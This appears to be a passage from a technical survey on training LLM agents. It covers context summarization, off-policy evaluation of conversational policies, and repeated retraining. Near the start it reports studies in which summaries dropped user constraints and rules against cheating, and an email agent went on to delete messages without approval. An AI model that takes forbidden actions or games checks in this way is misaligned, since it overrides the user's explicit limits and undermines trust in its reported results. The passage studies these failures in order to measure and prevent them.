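MEM1 joins the turns but applies an attention mask that stops each token from using text that was no longer in the context. Zhang and colleagues argue that masking can't remove the influence of deleted text if later text remains, because the model computed its internal representation of the later text while it could still see the deleted text. MemAct therefore cuts the trajectory at each deletion and starts a new segment from the edited context. Liu and colleagues show that a mask can work if every model call gets its own copy of its context and its original token positions. Their version matched separate calls to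 within rounding error, but wrong positions alone changed 260 top predictions.

Text that the model carries forward should count in the loss only once, where the model first wrote it, because it is an action there and only context afterwards.

### How a requirement gets lost

Suppose each summary has a 5% chance of dropping the passenger's instruction not to file anything yet. If the losses are independent and nothing restores the instruction, it has a $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ chance of surviving 20 summaries. Raising that chance to 90% would require a loss rate of about 0.5% per summary.

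In practice, the chance of losing an instruction is probably not independent from one summary to the next, since an instruction already in a short summary may be easier to copy into the next one. SUPO also repeats the first prompt in every segment, which protects requirements stated at the start but not those added later.

Measured loss rates can be much higher than 5%. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracked three rules against cheating on programming tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51, although the instructions explicitly asked them to include the user's constraints. In 44 real user sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of feature requirements, 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a feature requirement by reading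 the code it has already written, but the code doesn't show which files the user wanted left untouched.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which a user told an email agent not to delete messages without approval. The agent deleted none in 100 sessions before summarization, but made unauthorized deletions in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the constraint. Repeating the constraint in the next user message reduced that to 13 sessions, so the missing constraint was not the only cause. The 100 sessions came from 20 random seeds with five different follow-up messages each, so they are not fully independent.

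MemAgent's results look much better by comparison. A 3.5-million-token text requires about 700 memory updates, and even if forgetting caused the entire drop in accuracy, the loss per update would be well under 0.1%. But MemAgent has the question at every step, so it can look for relevant information. In an open-ended session, a summary is what *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) calls "a prediction about the session's future needs".

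### Judging a summary by its look or by its use

A judge who compares two summaries by reading them has to make the same prediction. Lu and colleagues give an example from a CodeGym task that counts pairs of students by comparing their heights. Before training, the model's summary described the task correctly and gave a count of 28. It reads well enough, but the agent can't resume from it because it doesn't record which pairs had already been compared. After training, the summary gave a count of 41 and named (5, 7) as the next pair. The count is correct for that point, although the summary misstates the last pair compared.

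The alternative is to compare branches by having the policy continue from each summary. The result depends on the policy as well as the summary. An abbreviation may confuse an early policy but be clear to a later one, so these preference labels go out of date, as the labels for clarifying questions do. A weak policy may not benefit from any summary. *ACM* (2026) reports that the effect of context management became measurable only once the policy could sustain long runs on hard tasks.

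Continuations are also noisy. In the requirement example, suppose success depends only on keeping the passenger's instruction, and one version of the first summary includes it while another drops it. The instruction still has to survive 19 more summaries, which happens 38% of the time. One continuation from each version therefore identifies the better summary in 38% of cases and gives a tie in the rest. With five continuations from each, at least one succeeds in about 91% of cases. A reward shared across the whole episode is even noisier, because one bad summary also lowers the reward for the good ones before it.

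*CompactionRL* (2026) measured both the rated quality of an agent's summaries and its success on software tasks when using them. A Claude model scored summaries from an agent trained with summarization 0.22 points higher on average than those from an agent trained without it. The gain was 0.33 for preserving requirements but only 0.10 for usefulness to the continuation. On tasks where both agents had written summaries, the agent trained with summarization solved 38.1% and the other solved 28.6%. The agent trained with summarization did better on both measures, but the analysis covered only 79 tasks, so the difference in success could be due to chance.

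Task success can also be misleading, because it reflects only what the final check tests. An agent whose summary omits a rule against cheating may even score higher. Explicit constraints therefore need a separate check. This is easier than judging the whole summary, because the judge can compare the constraints in the summary with the user's words.

#### Preference pairs for memory

Two summaries of the same history continue the same context, so the normalizing terms cancel and ordinary DPO applies. *COMPASS* (2025) sampled four summaries for each training query and discarded pairs in which both summaries led to failure or had success rates within 5% of each other. Training on the remaining 8,200 pairs reduced the average number of tokens per task from 2,847 to 1,993, while the success rate stayed about the same, at 87.3%.

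*Learning How to Remember* (2026) applies the same idea to notes that carry over to other tasks. The method writes several candidate notes from one trajectory and tries each on later tasks. A note scores zero if the task fails and between 0.1 and 1 if it succeeds, with higher scores for faster solutions. DPO then trains on the pairs of notes whose scores differ most. Both methods train a separate model to write the memory, so the model that reads it doesn't have to change with every update.

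DPO doesn't always work for memory. *MemReader* (2026) tried it for extracting facts from conversations, found no reliable improvement and switched to GRPO. According to the paper, DPO struggled because one extracted memory in a pair is often not clearly better than the other. *DeLoop* (2026) applies DPO only to an agent's actions, but the same model also writes its summaries, so training changes those too, with no objective to keep them useful.

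Several methods try to give summaries more specific credit without preference pairs. *ReSum* (2026) branches rollouts at the points where the model summarizes, and reports accuracy gains of 4% with rollouts 18.6% shorter. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives each summary its own advantage, based on how uncertain the model is about its progress when it has only the summary. In *AutoCompact* (2026), a judge first corrects the agent's decisions about when to summarize, the summaries and the actions that follow. The model learns from 1,052 of these corrected trajectories, and reinforcement learning then rewards only task success.

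The evidence for trained memory still comes mostly from search, question-answering and programming tasks with checkable answers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that MEM1 depends on rewards from such answers and leave open-ended tasks to future work. For a long conversation with a real user, a team would need to judge the continuations by preference, which adds noise.

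## Evaluating a new policy from logged conversations

Before releasing a new policy, a team wants to know whether it is better than the old one. The team may already have thousands of judged conversations, but they were all with the old policy. Suppose the railway company has stored 10,000 conversations with its current assistant and knows whether the passenger in each one ended up with the right claim. Averaging those results gives the current assistant's success rate. A new assistant would have asked different questions and received different replies, so its success rate could be much higher or lower. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate that rate from the stored conversations alone.

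### Reweighting the stored conversations

The basic method gives a stored conversation more weight if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. If $\pi_0$ is the policy that produced the logs and $R(\tau)$ is the score of conversation $\tau$, the expected score of a new policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,R(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_{\pi_0}(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_0}(\tau)}\,R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\pi_0}}\big[w(\tau)\,R(\tau)\big].$$

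The ratio $w(\tau) = p_\pi(\tau)/p_{\pi_0}(\tau)$ is the importance weight. The equation holds if the old policy could have produced every conversation that the new one could. Writing out both probabilities turn by turn, with $P_t$ for the probability of the reply to turn $t$, gives

$$w(\tau) = \frac{d_0(s_0)\prod_t P_t\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{d_0(s_0)\prod_t P_t\,\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

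The probabilities of the opening prompt and of every reply cancel, so the team needs only the probability that each policy gives to the assistant's turns in the log, not a model of how passengers or the ticketing system respond. The cancellation assumes that passengers still arrive with the same problems and would react to the same transcript in the same way, which may stop being true when the refund rules change. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, credit this use of importance sampling to work by Doina Precup and others in 2000.

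Suppose that at every turn the assistant either asks a question or takes an action. The old policy asks one third of the time and the new one two thirds of the time. Each question in the log then has a ratio of 2, and each action has a ratio of 0.5. Under the old policy, the ratios average 1, as they must, and their squares average $\frac{1}{3} \times 4 + \frac{2}{3} \times 0.25 = 1.5$.

The average square matters because uneven weights waste data. The effective sample size is roughly the number of conversations with the new policy itself that would give an equally precise estimate:

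$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}.$$

If the squared ratio averages 1.5 at every turn, regardless of what happened in earlier turns, then $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 1.5^T$. With ten turns, the 10,000 conversations have an effective sample size of about 173, enough to estimate a success rate near 50% to within about 7 percentage points. With twenty turns, the effective sample size is about 3.

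The loss occurs because the two policies rarely produce similar conversations. Over ten turns, the new policy asks at least seven questions in 56% of conversations, but the old policy does so in only 2%, so that 2% of the log has to represent more than half of the new policy's behaviour. A smaller change is much easier to evaluate. If the new policy asks on half of the turns instead of two thirds, the squared ratio averages 1.125 per turn, and 10,000 logged conversations of twenty turns are equivalent to about 950 from the new policy.

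Real turns are harder to reweight than this two-way choice because a turn is a text, and its ratio is a product over all its tokens. Two policies that make the same decision in different words can have a ratio far from 1. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* measured the log of the weight on four agent tasks, with new agents that took a random action in half of their steps. The log's absolute value reached 18 to 35, depending on the task, and at 35 the weight differs from 1 by a factor of about $10^{15}$.

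The probabilities may also be wrong. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, got the probabilities of logged responses by feeding them back through a model's interface. As a check, they included a copy of the logging policy. Its weights should all have been 1, but its effective sample size was 26% of the actual sample size.

### What the standard remedies do for transcripts

Precup's work also introduced per-decision weighting. It applies to each reward only the ratios of the turns that came before it or produced it:

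$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Big(\prod_{k=0}^{t} \rho_k^{(i)}\Big)\, r_t^{(i)}.$$

This helps if passengers rate every answer. In the example, ratings of the third turn would have an effective sample size of about 2,960 instead of 173. But if the only judgement comes at the end, all the other rewards are zero, and the one remaining term contains the full product. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) try to address such sparse feedback in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* by reconstructing an immediate human reward for each step. The result then depends on how good the reconstruction is.

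Self-normalized weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed scores but introduces a small bias. It can't make up for missing data, though. If one conversation has nearly all the weight, the estimate will be close to that conversation's score.

#### Weighting by state frequencies

For long problems, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoid the product over turns altogether. They weight each logged step by how much more often the new policy visits its state, multiplied by the ratio for the current action alone:

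$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{d^{\pi_0}(s)} \times \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

In their example, an agent walks around a circle of states. The old policy mostly goes clockwise and the new one mostly goes anticlockwise, so the weight of a long walk can be enormous. But both policies visit every state equally often, so the state ratio is 1 and only the single action ratio remains. In general the state ratio is unknown, and the method learns it from a balance condition, which requires each state's ratio to equal the average, over the steps leading into that state, of the previous state's ratio times the action ratio.

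Transcripts do not recur in this way. A transcript contains its own history, so there is only one path to it, and its probability is the product of everything along that path. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, write this out for the tokens of a single response:

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s_t)}{d^{\pi_0}(s_t)} = \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_0(a_k \mid s_k)}.$$

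The same equation holds for conversations, as in the derivation of DMPO. Multiplying by the current action ratio gives back the product the method was meant to avoid.

State frequencies help only if the team merges transcripts into coarser states, such as "travel date known, nothing filed". Suppose the old policy is in this state at turn ten in 40% of conversations and the new one in 60%. The state ratio is then 1.5, and the weight of a question asked there is $1.5 \times 2 = 3$, whereas the full product can be as large as 1,024. The estimate is right only if the merged state keeps everything that affects the policies' choices and the outcome. Merging can lose a passenger's instruction, as a summary can, and this biases the estimate.

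#### Doubly robust estimates

A different approach is to train a model $\hat Q$ of the new policy's Q-values and use the weights only to correct its errors. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the new policy's actions. For text, the team can approximate it by sampling a few responses from the new policy. Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimate works backwards through each conversation:

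$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(s_t) = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\Big(r_t + \hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

starting from zero after the last turn. Averaging $\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(s_0)$ over the log gives the estimate of $J(\pi)$.

Suppose a conversation has a single turn, and $\hat Q$ is 0.7 for asking and 0.5 for acting. The new policy asks two thirds of the time, so $\hat V = 0.63$. A logged question that led to success contributes $0.63 + 2 \times (1 - 0.7) = 1.23$, and a logged action that failed contributes $0.63 + 0.5 \times (0 - 0.5) = 0.38$. The estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the model is right, because correct weights make the correction remove the model's bias on average, and a correct model's errors average zero whatever the weights are.

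Jiang and Li also prove a limit that applies directly to conversations. When the state is the whole history and the reward comes only at the end, no unbiased estimate from a single trajectory can have a variance below

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[V(s_0)\big] + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\rho_k\Big)^2\, \mathrm{Var}\big(V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big)\Big],$$

unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. Here $V(s_T)$ stands for the final score. A doubly robust estimate with perfect Q-values reaches this limit. What remains is the luck of the replies, the quantity that also biases the multi-turn DPO loss, and the squared product of ratios still multiplies it.

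In the running example, suppose the new policy succeeds half of the time and each of the ten replies accounts for a tenth of the variance in the outcome. A doubly robust estimate with a perfect model then raises the effective sample size of the 10,000 conversations from 173 to about 590. Over twenty turns, it raises it from 3 to about 20. Chance variation in early replies adds much less error than variation in later ones, because the squared weight averages only 1.5 after the first turn but 58 by the tenth. A doubly robust estimate is therefore most useful when later replies are predictable, as they are from many tools.

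#### Clipping

Clipping replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. In the ten-turn example, a limit of 16 affects only conversations with eight or more questions, and it raises the effective sample size from 173 to about 940. But those conversations make up 30% of the ones the new policy would produce, and after clipping and self-normalization they account for only 7% of the estimate. If passengers get annoyed at the eighth question, the estimate will reflect little of that annoyance.

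A larger effective sample size after clipping therefore does not prove that the estimate is better. Landesberg and Narayan found the same with a more refined method of stabilizing weights. It raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80%, but the resulting estimates ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, which is close to chance.

They attribute the failure to poor coverage. If a share $\beta$ of the logged responses falls in the region containing the most typical 90% of the new policy's responses, the standard error of an importance-weighted estimate is at least $0.9/\sqrt{\beta}$ times a basic sampling error. This factor is about 2 at $\beta = 0.2$, and any mismatch between the two policies inside the region increases the error further. For policies that differed meaningfully from the logging policy, $\beta$ was between 0.19 and 0.49.

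### Evaluating decisions instead of text

The weights stay much smaller if the new policy changes only a few decisions. Suppose one component chooses whether to ask, search or file, and the same language model as before writes the text. The probabilities of the wording cancel, as do those of the replies, and only the ratio for the choice remains.

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) evaluate a health coach from logged conversations. At each turn, their policies choose a tool (search, code, email or none) and a style (concise or detailed). Ozolcer and Bae hadn't recorded the probabilities of these choices, so they trained classifiers to estimate them from the logs. They also clipped importance weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of the weights.

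The weight for a turn includes only that turn's choices, so the estimate describes a new policy that takes over for one turn of a stored conversation. It leaves out the context shift that the new policy would cause. Ozolcer and Bae say they don't claim an unbiased value for whole conversations.

The results also show how much a conclusion can depend on the definition of reward. Always using a tool had the highest total score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 for never using one. But never using a tool scored slightly higher on both parts of the reward when they were estimated separately, without the final weights. The ranking reversed only when the total gave these parts different weights for people with low and high health literacy. The data came from seven users and 280 rated turns, so the reported harm to particular subgroups is based on very few people.

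*Grounded in Reality* (2025) doesn't use weights, so it doesn't need the old policy's probabilities. It uses 400 held-out dialogues between pharmacists and patients, and derives what the pharmacist still needed to find out at a given turn from the rest of the dialogue. The model gets credit for asking about those things and for stopping once nothing is missing. The method is still restricted to logged prefixes. It also can't show that a question the pharmacist never asked would have been useful, because there is no recorded answer.

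### Estimating win rates

Logs for preference learning often contain comparisons instead of scores. Suppose each row holds a conversation $\tau$ from the old policy, a conversation $\tau'$ from a fixed opponent with the same opening prompt, and the judge's verdict. The new policy's win rate against that opponent is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{\tau \succ \tau'\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\tau \succ \tau'\}$ is 1 if the judge preferred $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The opponent stays the same, so its conversation needs no weight. If the old policy produced both conversations, each row can serve twice, with either one standing in for the new policy. This estimate uses the verdicts directly and doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model.

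Comparing two new policies directly requires weighting both conversations, with a combined weight of $w_1(\tau)\,w_2(\tau')$. If each conversation has ten turns and the squared ratio averages 1.5 per turn, the square of the combined weight averages $1.5^{20}$, and 10,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 3. Estimating each policy's win rate against the old one is far more precise, with an effective sample size of about 173 for each. But the two win rates may not determine which new policy would win a direct comparison, because preferences can be cyclic.

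When judges compare two replies to the same logged prefix, the prefix needs only one weight because both replies share it. Applying that weight changes the estimate from the win rate in the old policy's contexts to the win rate in the contexts the new policy would reach.

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) covers the more general case in which people rank a list of responses from one model and the team wants to know how well another model would match the rankers' preferences.

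#### Methods that don't need response probabilities

Many companies access their models through an interface that doesn't return the probabilities of whole responses. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) works without these probabilities, using human verdicts on an older model's responses to estimate a new model's win rate against a fixed pool of opponents. Language-model judges first predict the verdicts on the new model's responses. The method then corrects these predictions using the judges' errors on the older model's responses, giving more weight to responses that are closer in meaning to the new model's. It measures similarity using numerical representations of the texts, so it can match answers that have the same content but different wording.

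On Chatbot Arena data with GPT-4 as the new model, the estimated win rate was off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for a doubly robust estimate and 41.4 for importance sampling. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the new model, the errors were 1.0, 6.5 and 27.2 points. The correction assumes that judges make similar errors on similar texts. It also covers only single exchanges, and Xiang and colleagues leave conversations to future work.

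*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a new policy that samples $N$ responses from the old model and returns the one with the highest score. If ties are negligible, the weight of a logged response is $N F^{N-1}$, where $F$ is the share of the old model's responses that score lower. When $N = 4$, a response that scores higher than 90% of the old model's responses has a weight of $4 \times 0.9^3 \approx 2.9$. The team can estimate $F$ by sampling, and no weight can exceed $N$.

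These weights are bounded, but they multiply over the turns of a conversation. The mean squared weight per turn is $N^2/(2N-1)$, which is 1.33 for $N = 2$ and 2.29 for $N = 4$. If the policy selects in this way at each of ten turns, 10,000 logged conversations give an effective sample size of about 560 for $N = 2$ and less than 3 for $N = 4$.

### Missing judgements and recommender logs

Even for the old policy, the average score can be wrong if only some users leave a rating. Research on recommender systems has dealt with this problem for longer, because people rate only a small and unrepresentative part of a catalogue. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare showing someone a film to giving a patient a treatment: the outcome is known only for those who received it. They divide each observed result by its propensity, the probability $P_{u,i}$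 that user $u$ reveals a rating for film $i$. With $U$ users and $I$ films, the average error of a set of predictions is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{U \cdot I} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}} \frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}},$$

where $\delta_{u,i}$ is the error for one user and film. A rating with a 5% chance of appearing counts twenty times, once for itself and nineteen times for similar ratings that stayed hidden.

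One test used a complete table of film ratings, with about 5% of it revealed. One set of predictions mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and another made the same mistake with four-star films. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Averaging the errors over only the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which reverses the order, because people seldom rated films they disliked. The propensity-weighted estimates matched the true values to three decimal places.

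Clicks have a similar bias, because people are more likely to look at the top of a list. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) corrects for this when training a ranking system by weighting each click by the inverse of its propensity. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains that the propensity here is the chance that a user examines a given position. If 90% of users look at the first result and 20% at the fifth, a click on the first counts about 1.1 times and a click on the fifth counts 5 times.

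Suppose 80% of claims made through the railway assistant succeed, but only 10% of successful passengers leave a rating, compared with 50% of unsuccessful ones. The success rate among rated conversations is then only 44%. Dividing the number of ratings in each group by that group's propensity to leave one recovers the true rate of 80%. To estimate these propensities, the company needs outcomes for some passengers who left no rating, for example from a follow-up survey of a random sample. Ozolcer and Bae, whose users rated 80% of turns, instead predict the chance of a rating from features of the turn and the user. Their method works only if those features explain why people didn't respond.

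To combine the two corrections, we multiply the importance weight by one over the rating propensity. The propensity appears only once per judgement, so it doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. Both corrections fail if the log could never contain the result in question. For example, a model that always picks its most probable output leaves no record of the alternatives. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) studies this case for recommendations and uses importance weights for clicks instead of whole rankings.

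### Results with language models

Landesberg and Narayan compared 13 estimators on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five policies, using GPT-5's judgements as the reference. Self-normalized importance sampling ranked pairs of policies correctly 38% of the time. Generating new responses and scoring them with a cheaper judge, calibrated to a small set of reference judgements, ranked them correctly 94.4% of the time. A doubly robust estimate that used both the new responses and the logs reached 94.1%, so adding the logs didn't help. The test covered only single exchanges. Importance sampling would probably do worse on longer conversations, where the ratios multiply across turns.

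*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* tested agents over many steps. In each of six configurations, the estimators had to rank an agent and versions of it that took random actions in 25% to 100% of steps, and one configuration pooled two agents. A rank correlation of +1 means the order was right, and −1 means it was exactly reversed.

| Estimator | Average rank correlation | Lowest |
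|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |
| Self-normalized importance sampling | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Fitted Q-values without weights | +0.10 | −0.21 |
| Learned model of the environment | +0.82 | +0.67 |

The paper traces the self-normalized result's high correlations to ties between numbers too small for the computer to represent, so the result looks better than it is. The learned model, which simulates the environment's replies, did best. But most configurations had only five policies to rank, and it is much easier to distinguish a random agent from the original than to distinguish two successive versions of a trained policy. In one configuration, the 95% interval for the learned model's correlation ran from −0.91 to +1.00.

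### Correcting for the state distribution in training

The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in every batch of reinforcement learning. GRPO typically generates a batch of responses and updates the policy several times on it, so all updates after the first use data from a slightly older policy. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio for that token alone. Cai and colleagues show that the exact gradient also includes the state ratio, the product of the ratios of all earlier tokens.

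Their method, trajectory-aware policy optimization (TAPO), starts from this product. Used directly, it made training highly unstable. If the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the product after $t$ tokens is $e^{t\sigma^2} - 1$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, that is about 22,000 after 1,000 tokens. TAPO therefore takes the geometric mean of the ratios,

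$$\tilde\rho_t = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_0(a_k \mid s_k)}\Big)^{1/t},$$

whose variance shrinks roughly as $1/t$. Because this mean varies less and less along a response, TAPO also narrows the clipping range, from 0.2 on either side of 1 at the first token to between 0.0003 and 0.0004 at the last.

The geometric mean no longer estimates how often the new policy reaches a context. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the whole sequence is about 21,000 times more likely, but its geometric mean is 1.01. In a response of 20,000 tokens, TAPO's clipping limit at token 1,000 is about 0.5%, so a ratio of 1.01 exceeds it and training stops making that token more likely. TAPO therefore clips according to how far the policy has drifted over the whole prefix, while GRPO considers only the current token.

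The experiments used mathematics and programming problems, with responses of up to 20,000 tokens and eight updates per batch. The table gives average scores in percent. GSPO uses one ratio for the entire response, while RIPO uses token ratios and limits updates differently.

| Model and task | GRPO | GSPO | RIPO | TAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 11.1 | 12.2 | 14.3 | 14.6 |
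| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 24.2 | 24.6 | 28.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 27.7 | 35.1 | 40.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 52.4 | 53.7 | 57.2 | 58.6 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, GRPO and GSPO eventually collapsed while TAPO kept improving. But RIPO came within 0.3 to 1.4 points of TAPO without using the earlier ratios, so most of the gain over GRPO doesn't depend on them. The tasks also involved no users or tools. The method's mathematics applies to conversations too, but no experiment has yet shown that the gain carries over.

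### From the logs to a live test

Before the new policy exists, the team should record the probability of every logged decision, along with the model version and sampling settings, since these may be impossible to reconstruct later. It can also have the assistant vary its choice where two actions seem about equally good. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) finds that the logging policy can greatly change the accuracy of the same estimator. When the policy under evaluation chose among the ten best actions, logs from a policy that favoured good actions gave much tighter estimates than logs from one that sampled all actions equally.

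Once there is a new policy, the team should next check the weights without looking at the scores. The logging policy evaluated against itself should have weights of 1. The new policy's weights should average about 1. An average of 0.1 suggests that the log lacks most of what the new policy would do, or that the recorded probabilities are wrong. The team should then calculate the effective sample size at each turn, before any clipping, to see how far into a conversation the logs remain useful.

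A good effective sample size isn't sufficient, because it is calculated only from the conversations in the log and can't reflect those that are missing. In the ten-turn example, a log of 100 conversations has a 71% chance of containing none with eight or more questions. Its weights would then look fairly even, although 30% of the new policy's conversations would be of this kind. So the team should also sample some of the new policy's responses and check whether the log contains similar ones. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on logs if coverage $\beta$ is below 0.7. They set that threshold for detecting differences of about 2 points with some 5,000 single exchanges, so long conversations probably need a higher one.

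If the logs pass these checks, a doubly robust estimate is a reasonable default, with the Q-value model trained on different conversations from those it is applied to. The team can compare it with a self-normalized estimate and try several clipping limits. If the estimate changes a lot with the limit, it depends heavily on a few rare conversations. To choose among several candidate policies, Jiang and Li take the one with the highest lower confidence bound, and keep the old policy if no candidate's bound exceeds the old policy's value. Schweisthal and colleagues use a similar rule but widen the bounds to allow for the number of candidates, since the best of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If the same passenger appears in several conversations, the team should treat those conversations as one group when computing the confidence interval.

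If the logs fail the checks, more elaborate weighting is unlikely to make them usable. For single exchanges, the team can generate new responses and have people judge a sample. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting some reference judgements for every new policy, because a judge that is accurate for one policy may be inaccurate for another. In their benchmark, the adjusted judge overrated a deliberately unhelpful policy by 0.31, and the reference judgements exposed the error. For conversations, the team can use a simulated user or run a live test.

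Even a good estimate from logs needs a live test before a full release, because passengers may have changed since the logs were recorded. The team assigns each passenger at random to the old or the new assistant for a whole conversation. With about 1,500 independent conversations per assistant, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 65%. When there are many candidates, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* suggests ranking them offline, then testing live the best ones or those that are hardest to tell apart.

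## Repeated rounds of data collection and retraining

When a new policy passes its live test and goes into use, its conversations become the logs for the next round of training. The team samples responses from the current policy, collects new judgements of them, retrains the reward model on those judgements and trains a new policy to score well under that reward model. Methods like DPO skip the separate reward model, but each policy still affects the data used to train the next one.

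Over many rounds, the process might settle on one policy, cycle among several, or keep drifting. Even if it settles, that policy may be worse than another the team could have deployed.

### Stable and optimal models

A traffic forecast can send so many drivers down the recommended road that the forecast becomes wrong. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models that change their own data in this way. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. With $\ell(z;\theta)$ as the model's loss on a data point $z$, they define two kinds of solution:

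$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big], \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

The performatively stable model $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$ is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The performatively optimal model $\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}$ has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data its own deployment produces.

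Suppose $\theta$ measures how detailed the railway assistant's answers are, and $z$ measures how much detail a request calls for. The loss is $\theta^2/2 - \theta z$, so detail helps more when requests call for it, but the penalty for detail grows faster than the benefit. Thorough answers attract passengers with complicated claims, which raises the average of $z$ to $1 + 0.25\,\theta$.

On any fixed set of requests, the loss is lowest when $\theta$ equals the average of $z$. Each round of retraining therefore sets $\theta$ to $1 + 0.25\,\theta$. Starting from 0, it goes to 1, 1.25 and 1.31, and settles at 1.33. To find the optimal model, the team has to put the response of the requests into the loss before minimizing:

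$$\frac{\theta^2}{2} - \theta\,(1 + 0.25\,\theta) = 0.25\,\theta^2 - \theta.$$

This loss is lowest at $\theta = 2$, where it is −1.00, compared with −0.89 at the stable point, $\theta = 1.33$. But retraining would not keep $\theta$ at 2. Requests average 1.5 when $\theta = 2$, so the next round would lower $\theta$ to 1.5, and later rounds would bring it back to 1.33.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

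$$\varepsilon < \frac{\mu}{L}.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ bounds how far the data can move per unit of change in $\theta$. The strong convexity $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and the smoothness $L$ bounds how fast its gradient changes with $\theta$ or $z$. (The paper writes $\gamma/\beta$ for $\mu/L$.) In the example, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $\mu = L = 1$, so each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance to the stable point. If the average of $z$ were $1 + 1.2\,\theta$ instead, retraining would move $\theta$ from 0 to 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on, without converging.

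A penalty on large values can restore convergence. Adding another $\theta^2/2$ to the loss halves each update, and retraining then settles at 1.25 even with the stronger feedback. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves more generally that, for squared loss, enough regularization makes retraining converge however strong the positive feedback is. He also shows that two rounds of retraining can reveal the strength of the feedback. In the original example, $\theta$ rises by 1 and then by 0.25, so each step is a quarter of the one before. A team that trusted the linear model could calculate both 1.33 and 2 from those two steps.

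Perdomo and colleagues also show that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most $2 L_z\,\varepsilon/\mu$, where $L_z$ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in $z$. If $\theta$ must lie between 0 and 2, the bound in the example is 1, and the actual distance is 0.67. With stronger feedback, the bound is a poor guide to a stable model's quality. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst one available. If the average of $z$ is $0.75\,\theta$, for instance, retraining converges to $\theta = 0$. The loss after the data respond is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is 0 at that point and lower for every other $\theta$.

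### Four rounds of RLHF

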